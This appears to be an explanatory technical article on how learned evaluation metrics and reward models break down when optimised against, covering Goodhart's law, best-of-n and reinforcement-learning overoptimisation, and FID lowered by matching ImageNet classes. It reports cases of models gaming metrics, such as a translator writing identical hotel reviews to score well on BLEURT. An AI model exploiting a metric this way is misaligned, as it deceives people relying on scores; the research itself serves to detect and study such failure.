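# Exploiting learned evaluation metrics when they become optimisation targets

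## Learned metrics and how an optimiser can exploit them

A learned metric is a quality score that a trained model computes, wholly or partly, for an output such as a translation, a summary or a picture. Developers use it as a proxy, or measurable substitute, for the quality people care about, and many then select or train systems to raise it. The score can then stop reflecting that quality. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained an English-to-German translator to raise its score on BLEURT, a learned metric for text. The translator ended up writing near-identical hotel reviews whatever the source sentence said, and these received high BLEURT scores.

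Metric exploitation means raising a metric's score by taking advantage of its errors, so that the score improves more than quality does, or improves while quality falls. How easily this happens depends on how the metric computes its score and how strongly the developer optimises for it.

### From word counts to trained models

Human evaluation of translations can take weeks or months, while developers change their systems daily. In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, therefore proposed a fixed formula, a written rule with no trained parameters. BLEU measures how many of a translation's word sequences also occur in human reference translations:

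$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\, e^{1-r/c}\right)\cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\right)$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that match a reference, $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ the length of the references, all taken over a whole test set. BLEU's designers already had to block easy ways of scoring well. A word earns credit only as often as it occurs in a single reference. Papineni and colleagues give the example of an output consisting of the word "the" seven times. Every word of it occurs in the reference, so plain precision is 7/7, but the reference contains "the" only twice, so the rule reduces precision to 2/7. The first factor in the formula penalises short outputs, which can otherwise score well with very few words, as in their other example, where the two-word output "of the" has perfect precision.

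ROUGE, the usual fixed formula for scoring summaries, also counts shared word sequences. Neither formula can detect a paraphrase. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) used this example in *BERTScore* to argue for comparing meanings instead of strings.

*BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) notes that the weakness matters most when the competing systems are about equally good. On translations into English from the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), sentence-level BLEU had an average correlation of 0.475 with human ratings, compared with 0.818 for the paper's learned metric, also called BLEURT. More recently, *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) found that BLEU's agreement with human judges was close to chance for Spanish into Esperanto,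 while two learned metrics, MetricX and COMET, agreed with them best, although neither had been fine-tuned on Esperanto. For literary translation by language models, *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) cites a systematic review in which word-overlap metrics broadly matched the judgements of readers or experts in only one of the seven studies that reported both.

### How learned metrics compute a score

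Learned metrics differ in what they take as input and in whether human ratings entered their training at all.

| Type | Example | Input | Output | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching in a frozen feature space | FID | A set of generated images and a set of real ones | A distance (lower is better) | Photographs with object labels |
| Matching in a frozen feature space | BERTScore | Output and reference | A similarity | Raw text |
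| Regression on human ratings | BLEURT | Output and reference | A predicted rating | Synthetic sentence pairs, then ratings |
| Regression on human ratings | COMET-22 | Source, output and reference | A predicted rating | Ratings |
| Regression on human ratings | MetricX-25 | Source and output, with or without a reference | A predicted rating | Ratings and synthetic bad translations |
| Reference-free estimation | CometKiwi | Source and output | A predicted rating | Ratings |
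| Generation probability | BARTScore | Output with a reference or source | A log-probability | Text for a generation task |
| Preference model | Reward models | Prompt and output | A single number | Human choices between two outputs |
| Prompted judge | GPT-4.1 | Instructions, source and output, sometimes a reference | A written score, sometimes with a list of errors | General language-model training |

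A feature space is the set of vectors that a trained network computes from its inputs. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares generated and real images in the feature space of Inception, a network trained to name the objects in photographs. BERTScore does something similar for sentences with BERT, a language model that learned by filling in missing words. BERT turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector that depends on its context. BERTScore then pairs each of the reference's $m$ tokens (these words and pieces) with the most similar of the output's $n$ tokens and averages the similarities:

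$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\,\max_{1\le j\le n}\,\cos(\mathbf{u}_i,\mathbf{v}_j)$$

Here $\mathbf{u}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_j$ are the vectors of a reference token and an output token, and the cosine is highest when they point the same way. This average is a recall. The same calculation from output to reference gives a precision, and the usual score combines the two. The calculation applies a handwritten matching rule to vectors from a learned network and uses no human ratings of translations.

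BLEURT learns its scoring rule from human ratings instead of using a handwritten one. Sellam and colleagues fed the reference and the output into BERT together, added a linear layer that turns the result into a score, and adjusted all the parameters to reduce the squared difference between that score and the human rating. Ratings were scarce (5,360 training records for the 2017 test), so they first trained the model on about 6.5 million pairs made by altering Wikipedia sentences. They masked and refilled words, translated sentences into another language and back, and deleted words. The training targets in this first stage included each pair's BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore values.

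COMET-22 gives its network the source sentence as well. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues at Google built MetricX-25, described in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), from a language model with 12 billion parameters and trained it on WMT ratings collected between 2015 and 2023. They added a small share of synthetic bad translations of kinds that ordinary rating data rarely contains, including fluent text unrelated to the source, which is the fault in the hotel reviews. This is a sensible repair, but developers can only add examples of faults they have thought of.

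CometKiwi is a quality estimator, which scores a translation using only the source text and the translation itself. Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *COMETKIWI*, first trained it on 657,000 rated translations with references included, then tuned it on further ratings without references. Because it needs no human translation, an estimator is convenient for sorting web data or choosing among a system's own outputs, and both uses make it an optimisation target.

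BARTScore uses no ratings either. It scores an output by the probability that BART, a text-generation model, assigns to it given the reference or the source, on the assumption that good text is probable. Yan and colleagues suggest that text may therefore score well merely because it is easy to generate.

Preference models are trained on comparisons in which people look at two answers to a prompt, or two pictures, and pick one. Training pushes the score $s$ of the chosen output above that of the rejected one, usually by minimising $-\log \sigma(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A preference model is called a reward model when a developer uses its score as the objective for training another model.

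The newest type of metric is a general language model with no special training. A developer gives it the source, the translation and instructions, and it returns a score. The judge in *Hy-MT3* (2026), a technical report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, lists each error with its type and severity before giving a mark out of 100. According to *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect*, how well these judges agree with people varies widely with the rating scheme, language pair and subject matter, and a language model tends to score its own output too generously.

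### How researchers validate a metric

Researchers validate a metric by collecting outputs from many systems, asking people to rate them, and measuring how closely the metric's scores follow the ratings. WMT has used three rating schemes. In direct assessment, mostly non-expert raters score each translation from 0 to 100. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained annotators mark each error and weight it, generally 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. In error span annotation, a newer scheme, raters mark the errors and then give the translation an overall score themselves.

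Agreement at the level of segments concerns rival translations of the same passage: does the metric put them in the order the raters did? DiIanni and Deutsch, in *Don’t Sweat the Small Stuff*, proposed correlating the differences between such translations instead of their raw scores, a measure known as Pairwise Difference Pearson. At the level of whole systems, WMT uses soft pairwise accuracy:

$$\text{SPA} = \binom{N}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\left|p^{h}_{ij}-p^{m}_{ij}\right|\right)$$

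For each pair of systems $i$ and $j$ among $N$ systems, $p^{h}_{ij}$ is the p-value of a test of whether $i$ beats $j$ on the human ratings, and $p^{m}_{ij}$ is the p-value of the same test on the metric's scores. A metric scores 1 if it separates every pair with the same statistical confidence as the human ratings.

A metric can do well at the system level and badly at the segment level. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1, used as a prompted judge, had the highest system-level agreement in the 2025 competition, 0.849. Its segment-level agreement was 0.489, below the 0.554 of chrF, a fixed formula that counts shared character sequences. BERTScore and a similar embedding metric also did well on segments, scoring above COMET-22 and MetricX-25. Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain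 these results, but noted that the texts were longer and harder than before and covered more languages. *Hy-MT3* reproduces the 2026 figures, which average the two levels: about 0.83 for the best prompted judges, 0.746 for chrF, 0.736 for COMET-22, 0.677 for BERTScore and 0.575 for CometKiwi. Learned metrics as a group are not guaranteed to outperform fixed formulas, and a ranking based on one year's languages and systems may not hold the next year.

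Human ratings are also noisy. The Tencent team had ten annotators score the same 651 translations out of 100, and their scores for a single translation had an average standard deviation of 15.57 points. When translations were compared in pairs, the annotators matched a gold standard on an average of 54.7% of pairs and the team's judge matched it on 59.91%, although experts had derived that gold standard from the annotators' own scores. A metric with a correlation well below perfect may therefore perform about as well as a single human rater.

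The source of the rated outputs matters more for optimisation. A correlation measured on those outputs carries over to a new system only if that system makes similar kinds of errors. The cleanest test uses only systems that nobody tuned to the metric, but WMT now includes some that were. Lavie and colleagues recalculated the 2025 system-level results using only systems very unlikely to have been tuned this way, chiefly general-purpose language models and public translation services. The result for COMET-22, a popular optimisation target, rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while the result for chrF, which few developers now optimise, barely changed, from 0.789 to 0.786.

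### Four ways a metric becomes a target

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. How far a metric deteriorates depends on optimisation pressure, which is how hard outputs are pushed towards a high score.

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) formalises the problem for translation. An ordinary evaluation computes $M(x, h(x), r)$, where $M$ is the metric, $x$ the source, $h(x)$ the system's output and $r$ the reference. If developers used a metric $M'$ to build the system, its output depends on $M'$, and the evaluation computes $M(x, h(x; M'), r)$ instead. The paper calls this metric interference when $M'$ is the same as $M$ or related to it.

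Choosing which model to publish puts the least pressure on a metric, because the developer only picks the best-scoring of a few versions, and the metric played no part in training them. Models with errors the metric doesn't detect can still be selected. The WMT25 organisers used automatic metrics to choose systems for human evaluation. Some of the chosen systems wrote Serbian in the wrong script or answered in standard Arabic when the task called for Egyptian Arabic, and the automatic filter had flagged no major problem with them.

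Filtering training data affects a model indirectly, through the examples it learns from. Pombal and colleagues trained a small language model on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by the top scores of a quality estimator. They tried CometKiwi, a version of MetricX and a version of xCOMET, a relative of COMET. For English into Chinese, each filter produced the best result on its own metric, so scores on those metrics could not show which filter was best. Filtering with CometKiwi, for example, gave a CometKiwi score of 72.99, compared with 67.79 after random selection. BLEU also rose under all three filters, from 21.70 to between 23.07 and 26.16, so the translations had probably improved.

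Reranking applies the metric to every output. The system generates many candidates for each input and keeps either the one a quality estimator scores highest or, in minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, the one a metric rates as most similar, on average, to the others. Generating more candidates increases the optimisation pressure, but they all still come from a translator that the metric has not altered, which limits how strange the winner can be. The distortion is large enough that *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic ranking might favour systems that rerank. Pombal and colleagues found stronger distortion from MBR decoding than from data filtering. They suspect that using a metric to choose outputs generally harms evaluation more than using it to shape the model's weights, but their main experiments did not include training on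 the score.

Training on the score removes the limit that reranking leaves in place. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, the metric scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The method that Yan and colleagues used, minimum risk training, works in much the same way. It minimises the expected loss

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{\hat{y}}P(\hat{y}\mid x;\theta)\,\Delta(\hat{y},y)$$

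where $\theta$ stands for the translator's parameters, $y$ is the reference, and the loss $\Delta$ falls as the metric's score for the output $\hat{y}$ rises. In practice the inner sum runs over a handful of candidates, 12 in their experiments. The procedure needs only a number for each candidate, so it works with BLEU as well as with a neural network.

A developer can also optimise a neural metric more directly by differentiating it. The gradient shows how to change each pixel of an image, or each parameter of the model that made it, to raise the score fastest. A count of matching words has no such gradient. Under either kind of training, each update changes what the model produces, and after enough updates it can produce text that the original model would almost never have offered for reranking and that no human rater ever scored.

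## Why agreement with human ratings breaks down under optimisation

A metric's correlation with human ratings describes how the metric behaves on average over the outputs the raters saw. An optimiser, however, keeps only the highest-scoring outputs, some of which score highly because they are good and others because the metric overrates them. The proportion of each depends on the kinds of errors the metric makes.

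### How much of a higher score is real

Write an output's score as its quality plus the metric's error:

$$M = Q + E$$

Measure each quantity from its average, so that all three have a mean of zero, and suppose that $Q$ and $E$ are independent and follow normal distributions. The correlation between score and quality is then

$$r=\frac{\text{Cov}(M,Q)}{\sigma_M\,\sigma_Q}=\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_M\,\sigma_Q}=\frac{\sigma_Q}{\sigma_M}$$

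where $\sigma$ is a standard deviation, so $r^2$ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality. For normal variables like these, the expected quality at a given score lies on a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the score:

$$\mathbb{E}[Q\mid M=m]=\frac{\text{Cov}(M,Q)}{\sigma_M^2}\,m=\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_M^2}\,m=r^2m$$

Suppose a metric correlates with human ratings at $r = 0.7$, and we keep the highest-scoring of 100 outputs. If scores are normally distributed, the winner's score is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Since $r^2 = 0.49$, its expected quality is about 1.2 of those standard deviations above average, so 49% of the apparent gain is real and the rest is error. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse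 in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

In this simple case, the score overstates each improvement, but optimising for it further still improves quality. With 10,000 outputs instead of 100, the winner's score rises to about 3.9 standard deviations, and 49% of that larger gain is still real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the same slope and point out that it can't explain the falls in quality they observed, so at least one of the simple case's assumptions must have failed there.

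### Correlation among one system's candidates

Even in the simple case, developers often put the wrong $r$ into the formula. A validation study usually measures $r$ on outputs pooled from many systems and source texts, which vary widely in quality. Reranking chooses among candidates for a single source, which are much more alike. If quality varies less and the error stays as large, the correlation falls, an effect statisticians call restriction of range.

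Suppose $r = 0.7$ in the pooled data, so that quality supplies 49% of the variance and error 51%. If the standard deviation of quality among one system's candidates is half as large, its variance drops to a quarter, and

$$r^2=\frac{0.1225}{0.1225+0.51}\approx 0.19$$

The correlation is now 0.44, and choosing the best of 100 yields less than a third of the real improvement that the pooled figure promised. (Similar candidates may also share some of the metric's error, which would soften the drop.)

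In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) correlated each metric with human MQM scores for English-to-German translations from WMT's 2023 competition. Using samples of equal size, they first pooled all translations, then compared only translations of the same source, and finally kept only translations without a major error.

| Metric | All translations pooled | Same source | Same source, no major errors |
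|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.190 | 0.303 | 0.146 |
| chrF | 0.227 | 0.267 | 0.136 |
| BERTScore | 0.367 | 0.325 | 0.134 |
| COMET | 0.584 | 0.461 | 0.202 |
| CometKiwi | 0.561 | 0.411 | 0.182 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.680 | 0.450 | 0.301 |

COMET's correlation with human ratings falls by about two thirds from the first column to the last. The last column is the closest to how developers use these metrics, because reranking a strong modern system's output means choosing among good translations of one source. Even this column may overstate how well the metrics work for reranking, because its translations came from different systems, and samples from a single system probably differ less.

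A metric can agree with human ratings more closely on whole systems than on individual segments, because averaging over a test set cancels most of the error in individual scores. In data from 2018, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was above 0.9 across systems translating into English and below 0.5 across segments, according to *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019). Prompted judges have a similar weakness. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) separates a judge's overall agreement with the reference ratings into two parts: how well it distinguishes easy prompts from hard ones, and how well it ranks the answers to a single prompt. Only the ranking helps to choose an answer, but recognising easy prompts can account for most of the overall correlation.

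### When harder selection stops helping

The normal distribution makes very large errors extremely rare. If the metric occasionally makes enormous ones, the gain in quality can vanish altogether. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved this for selection above a threshold $t$, under three conditions:

- Quality and error are independent, and quality has a finite mean.
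- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. For two independent errors $E_1$ and $E_2$, the ratio $\Pr(E_1+E_2>x)/\Pr(E_1>x)$ tends to 2 as $x$ grows. In practice, when two errors add up to something huge, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it.
- High quality is much rarer than high error: for some $p>1$, $t^p\,\Pr(Q>t)/\Pr(E>t)$ tends to 0.

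Then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[\,Q\mid Q+E\ge t\,]=\mathbb{E}[Q]$$

When an enormous error is far more likely than exceptional quality to cause an extreme score, such a score carries almost no information about quality. As the selection threshold rises, the average quality of the selected outputs first increases, then falls back to that of outputs picked at random. Kwa and colleagues proved that average quality instead grows without bound if the error's tail falls off fast enough, as a normal distribution's does, and quality has no upper limit.

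They also looked for heavy tails in practice. When the Starling 7B-alpha reward model scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the scores were approximately normal. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify, and a direct search for token sequences with extreme rewards found only small gains. This suggests the error is light-tailed too, at least in the models they tested, so heavy tails probably don't explain most of the declines researchers have seen.

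Kwa and colleagues suspect that the breakdown comes instead from dependence between error and quality. In one of their examples, quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the metric makes errors only on outputs within one standard deviation of the average. Those errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a variance of 4. A score of 5 is then far more likely to come from an ordinary output with a large positive error than from an exceptional output. The selected outputs therefore stay ordinary however high the threshold is set, even though the errors have light tails and no bias.

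Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show how dependence can produce an outright reversal. They consider questions with right and wrong answers, where a reward model scores $n$ answers and the highest-scoring one wins. Let the scores of correct answers be normal with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers normal with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with $n$ and then falls towards zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

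$$n^{\star}=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

If correct answers score one point higher on average and the standard deviations are 1.0 and 1.3, the formula gives about 260 samples.

Choosing the higher-scoring of two samples improves on taking a single sample whenever the reward model ranks a correct answer above a wrong one more than half the time, and validation measures this pairwise accuracy. With many samples, the result depends on the highest-scoring correct and wrong answers, which make up a tiny part of any validation set. A metric can therefore pass validation and still fail when used to choose among many samples. Khalaf et al. and Yano et al. list the same possible outcomes as the number of samples $n$ grows: quality may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

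Yano and colleagues used six leading reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a mathematics or programming problem with a language model. Correct answers had a higher average score, but the scores of wrong answers often had a larger variance. This pattern can make accuracy fall as the number of samples increases, which happened in some settings.

### Where false reward comes from

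A metric can miss a translation error, so that the score stays the same when the translation gets worse. It can also reward an irrelevant change, so that the score rises when the translation is no better. In terms of $M = Q + E$, the error term $E$ rises in both cases, but optimisation treats them differently. It directly favours changes that raise the score. It neither favours nor discourages translation errors that the metric misses, so these spread when they happen to accompany something that scores well.

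*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) examines how much a false reward has to exceed other rewards to do harm. If a bad output scores higher than the best one, maximising the score can lead the model to the bad output. If the bad output scores below the best one but above the model's starting average, training may stall for a while near the bad output.

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) traces false rewards to three sources in the metric's training data. The first is noise-induced correlation, in which labelling mistakes can tie a meaningless feature to high ratings. The second is naturally occurring correlation, which arises without any mistakes, from the developers' choice of examples or annotators. The third is covariate shift, in which the generator produces outputs of a kind missing from the training data, so the metric's scores for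 them are unconstrained.

The researchers demonstrated each source with Sudoku, because a program can check whether a grid is valid. A generator received the first part of a grid and had to complete it. Its reward was a trained classifier's estimate of how likely the completed grid was to be valid. For each demonstration, the researchers planted a different flaw in the classifier's training data.

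| Source | Planted flaw | Classifier's test accuracy | Valid grids during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-induced correlation | 500 of 1,000,000 examples were invalid grids labelled valid, all ending in 7; no other grid ended in 7 | 99.3% | Under 15% |
| Naturally occurring correlation | 99.9% of invalid grids had a repeat in their last nine numbers | 99.9% | About 7% in the first 1,500 steps |
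| Covariate shift | Every grid ended in 1 | 96.5% | Under 10% |

In the experiment with mislabelled grids, about 85% of the generator's outputs eventually ended in 7, and the average reward rose above 0.8. A generator that imitated the examples labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, succeeded 74.7% of the time. The classifier's test accuracy did not reveal the problem, because only one example in 2,000 had the flaw. Under covariate shift, the classifier wrongly accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 ending in other digits.

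The same faults appeared with real text. Pang and colleagues trained a scorer on Chinese-to-English translations in which experts had marked the errors, then used it to reward a translation model word by word. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses as free of error, since an ellipsis is rarely the mistake in a sentence. During training, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose above three quarters. BLEU never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 before this training. In another run the model overused "conduct", writing that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence" of a virus. In a third it overused "in accordance with". Pang and colleagues suspect that banning particular words would only lead the model to overuse others, or to exploit features that are harder to spot.

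Pang and colleagues give examples of covariate shift involving length and repetition. The training data for a classifier of whether summaries were faithful to news articles included no summaries shorter than seven tokens. After a summariser was trained against this classifier, more than 90% of its outputs were two tokens or fewer. BLEURT's training data included almost no highly repetitive translations. When Pang and colleagues trained a German-to-English translator on BLEURT, its test score rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but its translations of long passages became more repetitive. Among those long-passage translations, the ones in which over 40% of three-token sequences were repeats averaged 42.7 on BLEURT, compared with 42.3 for those with under 20%. Training did not discourage repetition because BLEURT did not give repetitive translations lower scores.

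### Measuring over-optimisation

To see where quality turns down, researchers need a measure of how far optimisation has moved a model. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the original model produces output $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability after optimisation. The divergence is zero when the two probabilities are equal for every output, and it grows as optimisation makes once-rare outputs more likely. For choosing the best of $n$ samples, researchers calculate the divergence as $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which gives 3.6 nats for 100 samples and about 10 nats for 60,000. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest of $n$ scores grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log n}$, so it should rise roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

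Gao and colleagues used that square root as their measure of optimisation in 2022. Human ratings would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked its gold score. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, these curves fitted best-of-$n$ selection and reinforcement learning:

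$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each proxy. Without the $\beta$ term, the gold score would rise in a straight line, as in the simple normal case. The $\beta$ term bends the curve down, and Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to outputs drifting away from those the proxy learned from. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula from runs with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results at up to 60,000.

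Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell, and the change with size was smooth enough to predict the peak. More training data also helped, though less regularly, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, so the two methods cannot be compared by KL divergence. All of the curves treat the gold model as the truth, so they do not measure any gap between that model and human judgement.

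Developers often penalise KL divergence during training to keep a model close to its original behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't raise the gold score attainable at a given divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty has a more basic limit. If a score is heavy-tailed, a model can have an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, because it needs to produce extremely high-scoring outputs only very rarely.

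*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao and colleagues reported for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's choices between answers in place of the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the attainable gain depends on data. For a model with normally distributed quality, they proved that it grows, up to constant factors, as

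$$\sqrt{\min\{\log C,\;K\}}$$

where $C$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log C$, further optimisation adds no real gain. Data helps very slowly under this law: doubling the gain means raising $C$ to its fourth power, from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For their smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. A plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form.

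Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested whether a more accurate judge trains a better writer. Their judges were language models that compared two stories, either giving a verdict immediately or reasoning first. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on a fixed set of human-written stories. But when the judges were used to train writers, the immediate judges produced the writer with the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. One partly trained reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, also trained a better writer than a later version with 82.3%. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

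Raychev and colleagues confirmed that larger judges generally help, even when the judge is larger than the writer. Their results on the writer's size differ from the 2022 findings. With a reasoning judge, gold ratings peaked at about training step 130 for the largest writer and about step 320 for the next largest, although steps and KL divergence are different measures.

The gold judge was itself a learned metric, trained on Reddit votes for human-written stories. A different, larger judge preferred the immediate judges' writers in only 42 of 80 comparisons, too few to confirm the advantage. In one setting where the immediate judge had won on gold rating, the writer at its peak began 94% of its stories with the same line.

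## Lowering FID by matching ImageNet classes

Unlike most of the metrics discussed so far, which score one output at a time, FID scores a whole set of images. A developer can therefore lower it by changing which images are in the set, without improving any of them. How far it falls depends on what the network used to compute FID learned to recognise.

### Calculating FID

Heusel and colleagues introduced FID in 2017. It usually compares 50,000 real photographs with 50,000 generated images. The evaluator resizes each image to 299 by 299 pixels and feeds it to Inception-v3, a network trained to sort ImageNet images into 1,000 categories. The evaluator keeps the 2,048 features that the network computes just before its final classification and discards the classification. Each feature is an average over an 8-by-8 grid of positions, so it reflects how strongly a visual pattern is present but not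 where.

The evaluator then finds the mean $\mu$ of the feature vectors in each set and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. A mean and a covariance define a Gaussian distribution, and FID is the Fréchet distance between the Gaussian for the real images ($r$) and the one for the generated images ($g$):

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

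$\operatorname{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term compares the averages of the two sets and the second compares their spreads. With only one feature, the formula becomes

$$(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$$

Suppose this one feature is 1 when a picture contains a seat belt and 0 when it doesn't. Seat belts appear in 20% of the real photographs and 10% of the generated pictures, so the means are 0.2 and 0.1, the standard deviations are 0.4 and 0.3, and the distance is $0.1^2+0.1^2=0.02$. Of 1,000 generated pictures, 900 have no seat belt. If we discard 500 of those 900, seat belts appear in 20% of the remaining pictures and the distance falls to zero. The remaining pictures are unchanged, and any distorted faces in them don't affect the distance.

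FID values from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the software and the number of images. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) reports an FID of 5.30 for one face generator with the original TensorFlow version of Inception and 3.69 with the PyTorch version. The same generator's FID was 11.65 when computed from 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images instead of 50,000 of each.

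### Why the features nearly coincide with the classes

Inception turns its features $f$ into class scores $z$ with a single affine map:

$$z=Wf+b$$

Each class score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and a final function converts the scores into probabilities. Training therefore shaped the features so that weighted sums of them can separate the ImageNet classes. It did not reward the network for keeping information that doesn't help with this task, such as whether a face has realistic proportions.

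The standard network has 2,048 features and 1,008 class scores, so the match isn't exact, and the features can change in ways that leave every score the same. This seems to matter little in practice. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues computed the distance from class scores instead of features, the result was almost perfectly correlated with standard FID across training snapshots of StyleGAN2, a widely used image generator. They caution that this may not hold for other kinds of generator.

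*Fréchet Wavelet Distance* (Veeramacheneni, Wolter and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the effect with two photographs of one person and one of somebody else. Inception labels one photograph of the first person "groom" and the other "microphone". It also labels the second person's photograph "microphone", so its features place the two "microphone" photographs closer together than the two photographs of the same person.

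*Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues that averaging features over positions also makes them less sensitive to small local faults, and that distances based on newer networks such as CLIP and DINO have the same weakness.

### Which parts of a picture affect FID

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues mapped which parts of an image affect FID most. FID needs a large set of images, so they computed the statistics of 49,999 generated images and added one more. They calculated how FID would respond to small changes in each of Inception's feature maps for the added image, weighted the feature maps by this response, and combined them into a heatmap.

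They applied the method to pictures from a StyleGAN2 model trained on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 face photographs. The most sensitive regions were usually outside the face. ImageNet has no category for a person or a face, so Inception assigns these pictures to whichever category fits best, often an accessory such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a mortarboard. The heatmaps closely matched the area where the predicted object would be. On average over 50,000 pictures, the face also mattered less than its surroundings.

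In generated images of cats, the sensitive regions were mostly on the cat, since ImageNet has several cat categories, though background objects such as washbasins had some influence. To check the heatmaps, the researchers split the pixels equally into important and unimportant regions and added noise to one or the other. Noise in the important regions raised FID more.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues call these poorly fitting categories fringe classes. A low FID on faces requires the generated set to contain about as many apparent seat belts and bow ties as the real set, a match that has little to do with whether the faces are convincing.

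### Matching the most likely class

The researchers then tested whether matching these classes was enough to lower FID. They recorded Inception's most likely class for each of 50,000 real images and counted the images in each class. They then sampled images from the generator, discarding any whose class had already reached its count, until the generated images had the same class counts as the real ones. FID fell by 8.4% to 11.3% on five datasets, even though the generator was unchanged. On FFHQ, it fell from 5.30 to 4.70.

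A real improvement should also appear in the features of other networks. The team repeated the distance calculation with three of them:

- ResNet-50 is another classifier trained on ImageNet's labels. Its distance fell by 3.2% to 10.5%.
- SwAV learned from images without using labels. Its distance fell by 0.4% to 3.2%.
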